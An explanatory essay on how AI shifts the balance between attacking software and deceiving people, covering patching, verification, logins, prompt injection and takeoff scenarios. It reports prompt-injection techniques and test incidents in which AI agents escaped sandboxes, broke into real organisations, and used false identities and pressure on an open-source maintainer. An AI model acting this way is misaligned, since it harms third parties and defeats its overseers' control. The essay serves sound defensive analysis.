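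Repairing a flaw is harder than finding it. In DARPA's contest, for instance, the finalists' systems patched fewer flaws than they found. Schneier is less confident that AI can patch flaws than that it can find them, because a good patch requires understanding the whole program and testing more thoroughly.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI repairs only look correct. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source programs. Its patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which the model's patch failed and the developers' own patch worked. The model's patches held up in only 58.2% of cases, so nearly a third of those that had passed the tests were wrong in some situation the tests didn't cover. Most of these errors were ordinary bugs, and many may have been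 harmless, but attackers look for inputs that nobody tested.

Making software flaws easier to find also creates more work for the people who check the reports. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, AI-generated reports of flaws now arrive faster than people can assess them. The backlog forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a common tool for transferring data.

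Rewriting old code could remove many flaws without anyone having to find them first. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* lists the five most common types of weakness in the US government's catalog of flaws known to be used in attacks. At least three are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its assigned memory or uses memory it has already released. Some newer programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors automatically. Murphy and Stone mention a proposal to have AI translate old programs into such languages.

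Translation would help less with another weakness on the list, which lets an outsider control the name or location of a file the program opens. The mistake is in what the program allows, so a faithful translation would reproduce it. A translation that changed the program's behavior might remove the weakness by accident, but it might also break something the company relies on.

### What a proof guarantees

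Testing checks a program on some inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers.

Suppose the specification for the freight company's customer server requires that customers can open only the documents filed under their own account number. Testers might try a thousand combinations of customers and documents, but a proof would cover every possible combination, including malformed account numbers that no tester thought of. It would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they work by giving the program an unusual input.

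Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that however intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot do what is provably impossible, so proof is the only way to guarantee safety from advanced AI. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and they mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. Defenders could let an untrusted AI write the program and the proof, then check the proof themselves. They consider it "quite easy" to write a specification that requires valid credentials to get into a computer. An attacker with a vastly more capable AI would gain nothing by searching a correctly verified program for a way around that requirement.

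The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that its developers proved the kernel's entire C code correct against a formal specification. The proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, which attackers often exploit. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as a success but say it took "gargantuan effort", so they want AI to do such work.

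However, their example specification would not have stopped the man who phoned the accounts clerk. He had her password, and she approved his login request, so he had valid credentials. A perfectly verified login system would have let him in, and the proof would still have been correct. The company could write a stricter specification that requires a hardware key, but the key itself would stop the caller, and the proof would only guarantee that the software always requires it.

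A proof also depends on the specification's assumptions. If the processor doesn't carry out instructions as the proof assumes, the program may do something the proof rules out, so Tegmark and Omohundro want verified hardware as well. Verified software can also be configured badly. If an administrator gives all 200 employees access to the customer archive, the program will enforce that decision.

Ma and colleagues had to make assumptions of this kind even for small repairs. They could not feasibly prove every function the new code relied on, so they wrote short statements of what the existing functions do, tested them heavily, and assumed they were true. They also had to check separately that the version of the code they had proved matched the one that would run. The proof does not rule out errors in the statements or a mismatch between the versions, so an attacker could look for flaws in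 either.

### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

Formal verification is rare mainly because it takes far more human labour than programming, but AI is quickly reducing that labour. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in much of a proof automatically, while Lean needs more of the steps spelled out. On the simpler task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

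Tegmark co-authored the benchmark, and it gives some support to his optimism. But most of its tasks involved a single function, and a working server has thousands. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* uses a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggle with proofs about real systems. Newer models would probably do better on both kinds of task.

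Writing the specification may be the harder problem. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications it wrote, and the most common fault was leaving out some of the required behaviour.

The 95.1% is also a generous estimate of how much verification can help with repairs. The researchers used the developers' finished patches to help build the correct specifications, and a newly discovered flaw has no finished patch yet.

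*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a weak specification can pass unnoticed. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, so a verifier will accept the proof even though the program returns 0 for a list containing 5, 3 and 7.

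They then used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified code. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification. Almost 95% contained no statement of what the result should be. These programs weren't necessarily wrong, and the verifier still checked some properties, such as whether they would finish running. But a customer who heard that 99% of the code was verified would probably assume that more had been checked.

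Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. An incomplete specification is a likely cause, though the tests or the tools could also be wrong.

These failures may matter less for some security flaws than for programs in general. "Never write outside this area of memory" is a sensible rule for almost any program, and people can state it without knowing what the program is for. Verification could therefore eliminate memory errors long before it eliminated mistakes about who may see which file. To prevent those mistakes, even a far more capable AI would have to find out who the company wants to see each file, and the company may not have decided.

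### Getting patches installed

Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports, and the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to deal with, up from 11. The data come from more than 13,000 organisations.

These figures give a rough estimate of a typical organisation's exposure. Eleven flaws a year, each open for 32 days, make 352 days of exposure, or about one open flaw on an average day. Sixteen flaws a year, each open for 43 days, make 688 days, or nearly two open flaws. The estimate treats medians as averages and leaves out flaws that nobody fixed, so the true number is probably higher.

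If AI led makers to find and patch four times as many flaws of this kind, the organisation would have to install each patch in about 11 days to keep its exposure at the current level, and in about one day to cut it to a tenth of that.

Qualys, a security company that supplied patching data to Verizon, measured the same problem by counting each flaw on each machine separately (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). In 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after it joined the government's list, up from 27% in 2024. Around 9% seemed unlikely ever to be fixed.

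Companies fixed more flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth could come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Companies fixed 63.7 million cases before the flaw reached the government's list, 30% more than the year before, but the share of cases fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Qualys reports a median of 9 days to close a case, and Verizon reports 43. Neither company explains the difference. Qualys may be timing the fix on each machine, while Verizon may be timing how long an organisation takes to fix all of them.

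Verizon's researchers suggest that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go when people have to assess, approve and schedule each change. Abbasi concludes that companies need automatic patching, which Qualys sells. The slowdown is good evidence that current processes can't handle many more patches, but weaker evidence that automation would solve the problem, because some of the delay has other causes.

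Patching is slow partly because patches can do damage. Bursuc and colleagues recall that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million devices in 2024, including those of airlines and hospitals. Large organisations therefore test an update before they install it. Schneier suggests that AI could test each patch on a simulated copy of the organisation's systems, which might cut testing from weeks to hours. Ma and colleagues found errors in AI-written patches, which is a reason to keep testing them.

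Other delays have little to do with testing. Many internet-connected devices run software that no security team maintains, and some cannot accept updates at all. Schneier also imagines networks that find and repair their own flaws. He says software licences would have to change first, because makers decide when their customers get patches. Where nobody can repair a program, he suggests that AI could inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach it.

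Some of the software a company depends on belongs to someone else. Verizon reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, a 60% increase. If the freight company's payroll provider is slow to patch its server, the freight company can't patch it for them.

The backlog extends to products that could give an intruder wide access. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines still had flaws from the government's list. Software development tools did worst, followed by programs that run many virtual computers on one machine. Tenable also sells security products, but its figures are consistent with the others.

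### Limiting what a deceived employee can do

Staff training aims to reduce how many employees fall for a deception. At the 1.4% click rate in Verizon's simulated attacks, an attacker who emails 200 people has about a 94% chance of getting at least one click. If better training cut the rate to 0.5%, the chance would be 63%, and even at 0.1% it would be 18%. These figures assume that each employee decides independently, but they show how little a company gains from making most of its staff careful when an attacker needs to fool only one employee.

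Phishing-resistant login can use a hardware key, which stores a secret that never leaves the device. When the clerk logs in, her browser sends the key the website's address, and the key responds only if it matches the address where she registered it. A fake site has a different address, so it gets nothing that would work on the real one. The man on the phone would fail too, because he would need the key on the clerk's desk to log in.

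Even if the clerk believed everything the caller told her, she could not let him in this way. That makes the defence unusually resistant to better AI, because a more persuasive caller might deceive ten times as many clerks and still not get a password or an approval that was enough to log in.

Hardware keys also protect against thefts that involve no deception. A criminal who has an employee's password from an old breach at another company still can't log in without the key. The keys don't prevent mistakes, such as when the clerk sent the customer list to the wrong address.

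If the help desk replaces lost keys after a friendly phone call, the caller could still get one by pretending to be the clerk. He could also persuade the clerk to install a program that controls her computer after she has logged in, or ask her to send him the files.

Requiring a second approval helps with requests that login checks can't block, such as a large payment. If an attacker can deceive one employee in twenty, the chance of deceiving two who judge the request independently is one in four hundred. In practice, the second person may trust the first. If the second approves half of the bad requests that the first has passed, the chance is one in forty. That is half the attacker's success rate against a single approver, but ten times the rate the company may expect.

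A clerk who gets a call from someone claiming to be a colleague in IT support can hang up and call back on the number in the company directory. This call-back check works even if the caller imitates the colleague's voice perfectly, because the real colleague answers. It fails if the clerk uses a number the caller gave her, or skips the check because he says the matter is urgent.

A company can make some of these rules hard to skip. For example, its payment system can block a transfer until a second person approves it, even if an attacker has fooled the first. But the protection then depends on software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the payment system may not need to fool either employee. By May 2026, criminals had already built an exploit that bypassed a two-factor login. A company that neglects its software can therefore lose its protections against human error as well.

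### The cost of narrow permissions

The caller got every customer file through the clerk's account because nobody had restricted the account to the files she needed. Security professionals have long recommended giving each person only the access their job requires. Companies often don't, because determining the exact permissions takes a lot of work and mistakes stop people from doing their jobs.

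Cheap AI labour could change that, according to Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris on protecting AI laboratories against their own staff. His example is SELinux, a set of tools that can control in detail what each program and user on a computer may do. Few people outside the military use it because it is so tedious to set up. Someone might have to write a hundred lines of permissions for one small program, run it, find what they had forgotten and try again. An AI could do this work quickly.

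Shlegeris is "very unsure" whether this and several related measures, taken together, would radically reduce the overall risk. The claim about labour is easier to accept than the claim that they would, because setting permissions gives quick feedback. A program either runs with the permissions it has or stops. Permissions that are too broad are harder to notice, because nothing stops working. A company could also move a risky kind of access from its staff to an AI agent, but attackers could then try to deceive the agent.

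Narrow permissions reduce what a break-in is worth to the attacker. In the earlier example, breaking into a small company was worth $20,000 to a criminal, and cheap labour had lowered the cost of getting in through its people to $10,400. Suppose the clerk's account opens only a tenth of the customer files, and the intruder can't get any further from there. The break-in is then worth about $2,000, so the attack no longer pays. Even with the more persuasive AI, which lowered the cost to $2,080, the attacker would lose slightly.

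### What the fixes would cost an attacker

In the cost model, an entry also becomes more expensive when defenders reduce the attacker's chance of success. Suppose labour is a hundred times cheaper than before AI. If makers find and patch enough flaws to cut the success rate against software from one in two to one in twenty, an entry through software costs (1,000 + 1,000)/0.05, or $40,000. If new login methods cut the success rate against people from one in twenty to one in a hundred, an entry through people costs (20 + 500)/0.01, or $52,000.

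| Defences | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improves | $4,000 | $10,400 |
| Better patching only | $40,000 | $10,400 |
| Better logins only | $4,000 | $52,000 |
| Both | $40,000 | $52,000 |

People will be left as the main weakness if AI transforms software and companies leave their logins and approvals as they are, which is the case in the second row. The third row is just as possible, and in that case software is much easier to attack than people.

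When both defences improve, attacking software is slightly cheaper than attacking people, but the two would cost the same if attackers could raise their success rate against people from 1% to 1.3%. For a small company, it matters more that both attacks now cost more than the $20,000 the company is worth to a criminal, so an attacker who only wants money has no reason to try either. A state that wants this company's files in particular might still pay for one.

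All of these success rates are invented, and the reductions are not equally easy. The makers of the company's software would have to keep finding new flaws before attackers did, and the company would have to keep installing the patches. The login change is closer to a single project, because the freight company could buy 200 keys and register its staff in a few weeks, and the keys would still work against next year's phone calls. Old programs that accept only passwords and the need to write new help desk rules would slow it down. Still, for a company that wants to act, this human weak point is probably quicker to fix than its software.

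### Companies that fix neither

Many companies are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone accept that formally verifying all software might be realistic for some well-equipped companies, but say that most firms aren't like this. A proof that protects a new version of a program doesn't help a company still running one from ten years ago.

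These companies get some security improvements without any effort. When Google secures the computers that host other firms' services, or Apple secures its phones, their customers benefit too. But Murphy and Stone point out that many customers also run their own programs and systems, which they must secure themselves.

These companies also have weak incentives to improve their security. Murphy and Stone report that such companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack. A company also seldom pays for all the harm a breach causes. If the freight company loses its customers' card numbers, the customers and their banks bear much of the cost.

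Catching up with today's best defenders may no longer be enough, because AI also lets attackers build exploits sooner. Most businesses in the British survey had no policy of installing updates within two weeks. Meeting that deadline would be a great improvement on Verizon's median of 43 days, but language models can produce a working exploit within a day of a flaw's disclosure, as the PaperCut case showed. During those two weeks, a company with the policy may therefore be as exposed as one without it.

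Most of the businesses surveyed also lacked two-factor authentication, and many of those that had it probably use codes or approval requests, which an attacker can still trick an employee into sharing or approving. A company that is slow to patch may well be slow to change its logins too, which would leave it in the first row of the table. The $4,000 in that row is too high for such a company, because it is based on the attacker having to find a new flaw. If the company's server lacks last month's patch, someone may already have built an exploit for the flaw that the patch fixes.

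## What happens when AI agents are both attackers and targets?

Suppose the freight company gives an AI agent part of the accounts clerk's job. The agent reads incoming email, looks up customer files and prepares payments, with the same access as the clerk. An attacker might mislead either of them with a well-chosen message. But the agent is also software, so the attacker can practise on the same model in private.

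Attacks by agents are also harder to classify as targeting either people or software, because an agent that can write both code and emails can switch between the two. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test did this against a real software project.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Agents read many things that outsiders can write. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied these attacks through a large public competition, mention emails, documents and code repositories.

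In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia compares a planted instruction to the old joke of sending white text on a white background. A person would see an ordinary email, but an agent would also read the hidden sentence. Adrien Merveille of Check Point, another security company, describes a business that had agents search its connection records for signs of an attack. Intruders planted an instruction in the records, and an agent stopped logging their activity.

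Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A visitor could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending their own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equally reliable separation. It receives its owner's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of text, and developers can only train it to give the email less authority.

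The agent also can't ignore every request in an email, because its job is to handle requests. If a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, the agent may need to update them. A criminal can send the same sentence, so the agent, like the clerk, needs a way to check the request that doesn't depend on its wording.

This helps explain why few experts expect a complete fix. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) calls prevention impossible in the general case but says defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

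### How often the attacks succeed

The security firm Gray Swan has a test that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts to mislead an agent. These results are from July 2026:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
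| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. Some situations therefore seem much easier to attack than others, and repeating an attack in a difficult one helps less than the single-attempt rate suggests.

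OpenAI's own tests ranked the same three models in the opposite order, so even the ranking of one company's models depends on which attacks the testers use. Attacks planted in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into a chat with Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

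Safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. In an older test, Anthropic measured a hijacking rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The newer model probably did worse only because the attacks were stronger.

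With Opus 5, the attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't prove the risk is zero. If about 2% of the scenarios an agent meets were vulnerable, even a random sample of 129 would have a 5% chance of including none of them, and attackers don't pick scenarios at random.

Comparing these figures with the 1.4% click rate in companies' simulated phishing emails can't show whether employees or agents are easier to deceive, because the agents faced specialists trying to hijack them, while the employees mostly got routine test emails.

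An average success rate also means something different for agents than for people. An attacker whose message fools 1% of employees still has to find those employees. But if 1% of messages mislead an agent, the attacker can test messages in private until one works, then send it to every company that uses the same agent. Copies of a model are much more alike than employees are, so a message that misleads one is more likely to mislead others. It won't work everywhere, because companies give their agents different instructions and safeguards.

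The similarity helps defenders too. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can improve it for all its customers at once, and the freight company doesn't have to install anything. Finding an improvement that works is harder. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so its size is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from it.

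### Software flaw or social engineering?

Much of the security industry treats prompt injection as a software flaw. Clubic reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks it first among the risks of generative AI. Gilles Walbrou, technical director of the security company DataDome, compares it to SQL injection, although he adds that agents are less static than databases. On this view, developers should test for prompt injection, fix it and measure whether the fix worked, as they do with other flaws. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is evidence that this can work.

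Others describe it as social engineering aimed at machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security says that an agent already has the permissions an attacker needs, and "attackers just have to convince it to use them". His company examined 542,207 open-source components. Of the "skills" (packages of instructions for agents) that it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or misleading descriptions of tools, and none contained code that ran on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss an attack written in plain English. Ox Security has a commercial interest in finding such threats.

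If social engineering requires a human target, prompt injection is a technical vulnerability, because the agent is software. The attacker plants text that makes the agent do something it should refuse. But the most dependable defences also protect a company from a deceived employee, such as giving the agent narrow permissions or having a person approve its payments. They limit the damage even when nobody has found a way to stop the deception.

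The choice of label could also distort breach statistics. In a hypothetical set of 100 break-ins, 40 begin with a deceived employee, 40 with an ordinary software flaw and 20 with a misled agent. Software accounts for 60% if analysts count the agents as software, but deception accounts for 60% if they group the agents with the employees. An apparent change in how most break-ins begin might therefore reflect only a change in classification.

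### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack by AI agents began as a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they used flaws in OpenAI's own systems to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

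Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face by combining login secrets that users had left exposed online with zero-days in the company's software. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. The disclosure describes how the agents got in through the software that processes datasets. The company's investigators had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

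The agents didn't deceive anyone at Hugging Face, but one proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset to ask for access. It raised the ethical concern itself and asked the others to agree or object. Another agent rejected the idea because it would mean social engineering outside the test. Meanwhile, agents in the same group were breaking into real servers, so their objections to social engineering evidently did not extend to hacking.

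Some agents influenced each other much as the caller influenced the clerk. One agent had paused because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems seemed to be outside its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and continued. False authority and urgency are also common in human fraud. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part.

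Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

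In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It exploited weaknesses in the company's systems and reached several hundred rows of data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used login credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one through exposed login credentials and a well-known kind of flaw.

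The research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

### False identities in a British test

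The attack that used both routes took place in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them as part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

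That agent wrongly connected a real open-source project with its target, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It submitted malicious code to the project under a false name. The code could do nothing until the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, accepted it, so the agent pressed him to approve it and sent targeted emails to him and another developer. It also planted instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding agent.

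Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent argued with him, then used a second false identity to support the first. According to the technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that the support would look independent. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

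Willison is not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them open internet access and disabled the filters. This is a fair criticism of the test, and AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But open internet access doesn't explain why an agent with a technical task deceived people. AISI never told it to do so, and thinks it did so as a by-product of persisting with a difficult goal.

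### How much the five cases can show

The table lists the main targets in these incidents. It leaves out OpenAI's own research systems and an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI reports that its agents broke into both through software.

| Target | Route through software | Route through people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Zero-days and exposed login secrets | An agent proposed it and another objected | Break-in |
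| Company with the fictional target's name | Weaknesses in its systems | None reported | Break-in |
| Security company | Malicious package | None reported | Break-in |
| Company found by scanning | Known kind of flaw and exposed login secrets | None reported | Break-in |
| Open-source project in AISI's test | Malicious code | False identities and targeted emails | Refused |

Four of the five attacks in the table went through software alone and succeeded. The only one that tried to deceive people failed. If we read the table as a forecast, it would suggest that AI attackers prefer software and do better with it.

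This is weak evidence for either claim, because all five cases came from cyber tests that rewarded technical work, and a simulated network normally has no employees to deceive. The agents at Hugging Face kept going after most had found the answers they needed, because they had read that the scoring also required the intended exploit, though OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. An agent given a company's phone directory and a reward for getting a payment approved might behave differently.

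The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A criminal could remove these protections, but would also choose the agent's targets and perhaps its methods, so the agent's own tendencies would matter less.

Because the tests favoured software, AISI's one case is more informative about deceiving people than the four break-ins are about attacking software. It shows that an agent can turn to deception without being asked when a person stands between it and its goal, but not how often that would happen. A better test would put a software flaw and a deceivable member of staff in the same simulated company, reward both routes equally and count how often agents choose each.

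### XZ Utils

People had already used a patient version of the same strategy. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, added a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

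Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The attacker won Collin's trust to plant a backdoor. If the backdoor had spread, an investigator at a victim company would have found that the intruder entered through software, and might well have recorded the breach as a software attack. But the attack depended on deceiving one overworked volunteer, whom the company had never employed and could not have trained.

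This combination lets one deception reach as many systems as a widespread software flaw. As an invented example, suppose an attempt to win a maintainer's trust costs $200,000 in skilled labour and $5,000 in other expenses, and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs $2.05 million on average, or $205 per server if it gives access to 10,000 servers. If labour were a hundred times cheaper, each success would cost $70,000, or $7 per server.

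AI would not shorten the wait for trust in the same way, because a stranger who offers a hundred improvements in a week may arouse suspicion. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, while the agent in AISI's test was exposed within two days. But an attacker with cheap AI could build trust in fake contributors on hundreds of projects at once.

Maintainers can also use AI to examine every proposed change, no matter how long they have known the contributor. If this review is good enough to find a hidden backdoor, an attacker gains little from being trusted. Otherwise, the security of every computer that runs the program still depends partly on the maintainer's judgement of people.

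## How would the balance shift in a fast or a slow intelligence explosion?

A sudden jump in AI capability would speed up some parts of cyber defence far more than others. AI can search the freight company's software for flaws around the clock, but the company's only administrator can't work without rest, and its directors may meet only once a quarter. Whether attackers would do better against software or people therefore depends partly on how long the jump lasts and who has the strongest AI in the meantime.

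The scenarios here are based on stated assumptions and are not forecasts. The fast one lasts six months and the slow one five years, and AI ends up equally capable in both. Some writers use "slow" for much longer periods. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates a slow takeoff with machines that gain two points a year on an imaginary scale, taking fifty years to get from an average person's score of 100 to Einstein's 200.

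### Steps that wait for people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect people to lag behind technology. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. With only technology moving ten times faster, people would have to make decisions as if they were awake for just an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis, for example, would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

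Defending a company requires finding flaws in its software, writing fixes, installing them, and changing the procedures that let attackers deceive its staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect computer science to speed up more than most fields because it needs few slow physical experiments. That should help with finding flaws and writing fixes. But installing fixes depends on people to test and approve them, and new procedures depend on managers to agree to them and staff to learn them.

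Suppose it takes 60 days to find a flaw and 20 to write and test the fix. The freight company then takes 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's data, so it is protected 123 days after the search began. If AI makes the first two steps twenty times faster, they take four days and the total falls to 47. Installation's share of the delay rises from about a third to more than nine-tenths. Speeding up the first two steps further could save at most four more days, unless AI also changed how the company installs software.

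At that pace, six months leaves room for about four rounds of installation, one after another, and five years for more than forty.

Changes to human procedures may be delayed even longer, although the work itself can be quick. If the freight company's directors meet every three months and a proposal to buy hardware keys just misses a meeting, the wait for the next one takes up half of the fast jump but only a twentieth of the slow one.

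MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a delay of this kind in the American rollout of Covid vaccines. A key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Faster research would not have shortened the notice period.

People can hurry in an emergency. A company that sees attackers break into its competitors might install a patch the same day. But it might also skip the tests that would have caught a faulty patch, and Kennedy's remark suggests haste can make important decisions worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers could help significantly, though the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still delay good decisions.

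A company could avoid much of the wait by letting an AI agent approve and install every fix. But the agent would need authority over all the company's machines, which would make it an attractive target for prompt injection.

### Who has the strongest AI

The table shows which route these assumptions make easier against an ordinary company. It assumes that whoever is behind trails the leader by five months. That is within AISI's estimate of the recent lag of open-weight models, but it might be quite wrong in an intelligence explosion.

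| Strongest AI | Six-month jump | Five-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have it first | Software, at almost every company | Software at first, then people at companies that patch quickly |
| Defenders have it first | Software at companies that patch slowly, people at those that patch quickly | Either route at neglected companies, neither at careful ones |
| Both get it together | Software, until companies install the fixes | Varies with each company's habits |

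If attackers have the strongest AI during a fast jump, they find flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Even a company that installs every patch on the day it appears is exposed, because these flaws have no patch yet. The makers learn of a flaw only when someone notices an attack. They then have to write the fix with weaker AI, and the 43-day wait begins only after that.

Employees would be no harder to deceive than before, and more capable AI might make them easier to deceive. But attackers would have less reason to try while they could break into almost every company through its software without needing anyone to answer a message. Because each use of a zero-day can reveal it, a state with a few especially valuable ones might save them and deceive an employee by phone instead.

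A five-month lag matters much less in a slow jump. If progress is steady, five-sixths of the gain in a six-month jump happens during the lag, but only a twelfth of the gain in a five-year jump does. In the slower jump, the defenders' AI would soon find many of the flaws that attackers were using. Companies that patched quickly would become harder to enter through software, so attackers would have more reason to target their employees, unless those companies had also used the time to change their logins and approvals.

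### A defender's lead

Defenders could find and fix many flaws before attackers had comparable AI. But finding a flaw first doesn't guarantee that defenders will fix it before attackers can exploit it. Nearly all the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced them.

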